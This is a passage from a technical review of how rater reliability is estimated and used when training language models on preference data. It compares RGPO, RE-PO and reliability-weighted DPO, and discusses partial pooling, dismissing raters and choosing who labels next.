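| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
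| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO raised 32 of 36 results, counting AlpacaEval scores without the length adjustment, and lowered the other four, all for Qwen. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, and ten of those came with SimPO. The large SimPO gains on HelpSteer2 mostly make up for losses caused by SimPO alone. Llama's Arena-Hard score fell from 36.9% to 6.1% after SimPO alone, and only to 26.1% with RGPO. Qwen's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score was lower after training on HelpSteer2 than before, with or without RGPO.

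### Where RGPO's gains come from

Huang and colleagues also tested the two parts of RGPO separately, using DPO, Llama and MultiPref.

| Version | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | AlpacaEval, adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Rater model only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the rater model, but not necessarily from its estimates of rater reliability. The model labelled 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under unweighted voting, so RGPO trained on 7,424 comparisons instead of 9,177. This 19% cut accounts for the similar saving in training time that the paper presents as greater efficiency. Dropping close comparisons may help by itself.

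Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing labels that raters had marked as unsure or random guesses, which gave an adjusted AlpacaEval score of 36.1%. But this removed only 4% of the labels, too few to settle the question. A better test would drop as many comparisons as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest unweighted votes.

Chance could also explain the result. The weights run from 0.50 to 0.69 with $\lambda = 2.5$ and from 0.50 to 0.66 with $\lambda = 3$, so the two settings should produce nearly the same model. But the adjusted AlpacaEval scores were 36.4% and 39.1%, a difference as large as RGPO's gain over DPO. The paper lists a single random seed, so differences of two or three points may not replicate.

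Stronger weighting did not help either. When Huang and colleagues used $s_i$ itself as the weight, so that evenly split comparisons had zero weight, the adjusted score was 35.5%, about the same as for DPO alone.

### Low scores from raters with few labels

Most MultiPref raters had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that scores below 0.4, which are close to what guessing would produce, came mainly from raters who gave very few labels.

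RGPO's scoring method makes this likely. For example, a rater with six labels might be right on two of three comparisons where A was better and one of two where B was better, but wrong on the only tie. The score is the average of 67%, 50% and 0%, or 0.39, so the single mistake on a tie removes a third of the possible score.

Partial pooling would move this rater most of the way back to the average. If each row has a population mean of 65% and $\kappa = 10$, the three estimates become 65%, 62% and 59%, and the score rises to 0.62. In MultiPref, partial pooling should remove most of the very low scores, but a rater who labeled many items and scored low would keep the low score. This prediction follows from the mathematics of shrinkage, but Huang and colleagues did not test it.

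Even if the prediction is right, the trained model might hardly change, because twenty raters with ten labels each would supply 200 of MultiPref's 41,844 labels, or 0.5%. Better estimates of these raters' errors matter more when a developer is deciding which raters to keep.

HelpSteer2 cannot be used to test the prediction, because RGPO had to treat label positions as raters there. The six positions scored between 0.48 and 0.70. Huang and colleagues take these differences, and the gains in training, as signs that positions carry useful information. But that information may be about the items rather than the raters. The later positions contain only the comparisons that received extra labels, and these may be harder. The share of ties also rose from 12% to 32%, so the dropped comparisons could explain the gains here too.

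### Estimating reliability during training

RGPO's rater model uses only the votes. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, also use the language model's own predictions as training proceeds. If the model gives the rater's choice a probability $p$ and the rater's reliability is $\eta_j$, the probability that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_j}{p\,\eta_j + (1-p)(1-\eta_j)}$$

Training uses $w$ as a soft target, and the average of a rater's $w$ values becomes the new $\eta_j$. If the model gives a rater's choice a probability of 20%, the label is still 69% likely to be correct when $\eta_j = 0.9$, but only 27% likely when $\eta_j = 0.6$. The method can reinforce the model's mistakes, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail if the starting model were badly misaligned.

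They compared it with DPO on two kinds of data. One used prompts from UltraFeedback and did not identify raters, so every label shared a single reliability. The other was MultiPref, where each of the 227 raters had a separate reliability. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores.

| Data | Reliabilities estimated | Model | DPO | With RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts | 1 | Mistral 7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
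| UltraFeedback prompts | 1 | Llama 3 8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref | 227 | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiPref | 227 | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The average gain from RE-PO was no larger with 227 individual reliabilities than with one shared reliability. RE-PO may therefore help mainly by giving less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability, regardless of who gave them. Training on MultiPref with one shared reliability would show how much the individual estimates add, but the main experiments do not include this comparison.

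On the UltraFeedback data, Cao and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which gives every label the same soft target and so amounts to complete pooling. RE-PO had a higher adjusted score than label smoothing in six of eight settings. rDPO, a corrected loss with one error rate for the whole dataset, scored 28.1% and 37.3%, slightly worse than DPO.

Cao and colleagues checked the reliability estimates by adding known amounts of noise to copies of a dataset, with one or two simulated raters. The estimates followed the true values closely, but each rater had a whole copy of the dataset, so the test does not cover raters with few labels.

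RE-PO has no population model, but it does shrink estimates for raters with few labels toward a starting value, which the analyst sets to $\eta = 0.9$ for every rater. Each batch containing a rater's labels moves that rater's estimate a tenth of the way to the batch's average, so after five such batches the starting value still has a weight of 59%. The starting value therefore works like a fixed prior. Estimates for raters with many labels eventually stop becoming more precise, because the moving average gives old batches less and less weight.

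*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own reliability $w_i$, which needs no rater identities:

$$P(\text{observed label}) = \tfrac12 + \left(w_i - \tfrac12\right)m_i$$

Here $m_i$ measures how strongly the model agrees with the label, from −1 to 1. At $w_i = \tfrac12$ the label has no effect on training. Because each comparison has its own weight, training could discount any label by lowering its weight. The method therefore relies on most comparisons being reliable and adds a penalty that limits low weights to the few comparisons that do not fit the model. It cannot use a rater's mistakes on other comparisons to judge whether a label is doubtful.

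### Pooled and unpooled estimates in trained models

No published study appears to have trained the same language model on pooled and unpooled estimates of rater error and compared the results. Huang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues compare training that uses their rater models with training that ignores raters. Paun and colleagues compare pooled and unpooled models, but they evaluate them by the labels the models recover.

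Raj's test on PRISM is the nearest comparison, though it pools how raters use a rating scale, not how often they err. With about three ratings per rater, partial pooling did worse than fitting a single line to everyone (complete pooling). It did better from five ratings onwards, whereas separate fits for each rater needed 20 to match the single line. Shrinkage with the right population variance should not do worse on average than complete pooling, so the estimated amount of shrinkage was probably wrong at three ratings. Even with all the data, partial pooling gave worse predictions than the single line for 28% of raters.

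Raj's formula predicted an 18% improvement on MultiPref, but the actual improvement was only 0.5%. Raj attributes the gap to the five-point preference scale, which does not fit the normal distributions the method assumes.

Raj also used the pooled estimates to relabel PRISM comparisons with adjusted rewards, then trained new models on them by DPO. This raised accuracy on unseen users' comparisons by 8.8 points for Llama 3 8B and 12.9 for Mistral 7B. In a separate reinforcement-learning test, training with the unadjusted reward broke down as the model moved away from its starting point, but training with the adjusted reward did not. Neither test included a model trained on separate, unpooled fits, so the gains may come from adjusting for individual raters rather than from pooling.

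Research on training ordinary classifiers gives reasons to expect pooling to help. Some methods train the classifier and estimate a confusion matrix for each rater at the same time. *Coupled Confusion Correction* (2023) shows that only a rater's own labels adjust that rater's matrix in these methods, so the matrix stays poorly estimated when the rater has given few labels. *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* (2020) found that raters in two real datasets often made the same mistakes. A population model can learn these shared mistakes once instead of separately for each rater.

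### Removing a rater

A developer may want to remove raters whose true accuracy is below 60%. In the population used above, 7% of raters are below that threshold. If each rater answers five check questions and the developer dismisses everyone whose raw score is below 60%, about 13% of raters will be dismissed, and around 77% of those dismissed will have a true accuracy above the threshold. A rule based on the pooled estimate would dismiss nobody, as calculated earlier.

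The decision needs the probability that a rater is below the threshold, which depends on the whole posterior distribution.

| Record | Pooled estimate | Standard deviation | Probability that accuracy is below 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers yet | 75% | 9 points | 7% |
| 2 of 5 | 68% | 9 points | 19% |
| 121 of 180 | 68% | 3 points | 1% |

The last two raters have the same estimate but deserve different treatment. If keeping a bad rater does five times as much harm as dismissing a good one, the developer should dismiss anyone whose probability of being bad is above one in six. This rule dismisses the rater with 2 of 5 and keeps the one with 121 of 180. It would usually be better to give the first rater more check questions before deciding.

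Liu and colleagues found that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal inspector who knew how the public would divide on each comparison would have to check 100 to 500 labels to tell a careful rater from one who often chooses at random. Most comparisons in those datasets are close, so careful and careless raters give similar labels. A company that reviewed its raters every week would have to inspect a few hundred labels from each one every time.

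They propose asking raters to repeat some comparisons instead. If a rater pays attention to a share $\eta$ of comparisons, and a share $\delta$ of those repeated with attention still get a random answer, the two labels match with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\eta\,(1-\delta)$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, a rater who is attentive 95% of the time gives matching labels on 93% of repeats, and one who is attentive 80% of the time does so on 86%. Telling these two apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction would take about 220 repeats.

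Ghafouri and colleagues suggest reducing a rater's weight in training instead of removing the rater. Their reliability score combines four measures of consistency, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest. Taking the lowest is risky when data are sparse. If a rater's true consistency is 80% on all four measures and each estimate has an independent standard error of 10 points, the lowest will average about 70%. An equally consistent rater with more data would score closer to 80%, so the method penalises raters with few labels. Shrinking each estimate before taking the lowest would reduce the penalty.

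Removing a rater's past labels helps little if the rater model is good. The model gives a small weight to labels from someone who is 60% accurate, and those labels still carry some information. Dropping the rater from future work makes more sense, because the same money could buy better labels.

### Choosing who labels next

In the three-rater example, the probability that A is better was 44%, so choosing B would be wrong 44% of the time. One more label from a rater who is 84% accurate would reduce the expected error to 16%, and one from a rater who is 72% accurate would reduce it to 28%. An extra label would reduce the error less on a unanimous comparison, so the next label is more useful on a disputed one.

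In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the comparison and the rater together. Each method scores every possible pairing of a comparison with a rater, for example by how much the new label should reduce uncertainty about the rewards, and requests the label with the highest score. The best rater can depend on the comparison. In the sensitivity model, a label's information about the reward gap $\Delta$ is $\beta_j^2\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the rater prefers the better response. When the gap is 1, a rater with $\beta = 2$ provides seven times as much information as one with $\beta = 0.5$. When the gap is 4, the less sensitive rater provides about 20 times as much, because the more sensitive rater almost always picks the better response and so reveals little about how much better it is.

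These scores should also count how much a label would improve the estimate of the rater's accuracy. The raters with 2 of 5 and 121 of 180 correct answers have the same estimated accuracy, so their votes on a new comparison carry the same weight. But 20 more check questions would reduce the standard deviation of the first rater's estimate from 9.1 points to about 6.8, and the second's only from 3.3 to 3.1. A rule that selected raters by raw accuracy would stop asking the first rater, who got 40% right, and would never collect the labels that could correct that figure.
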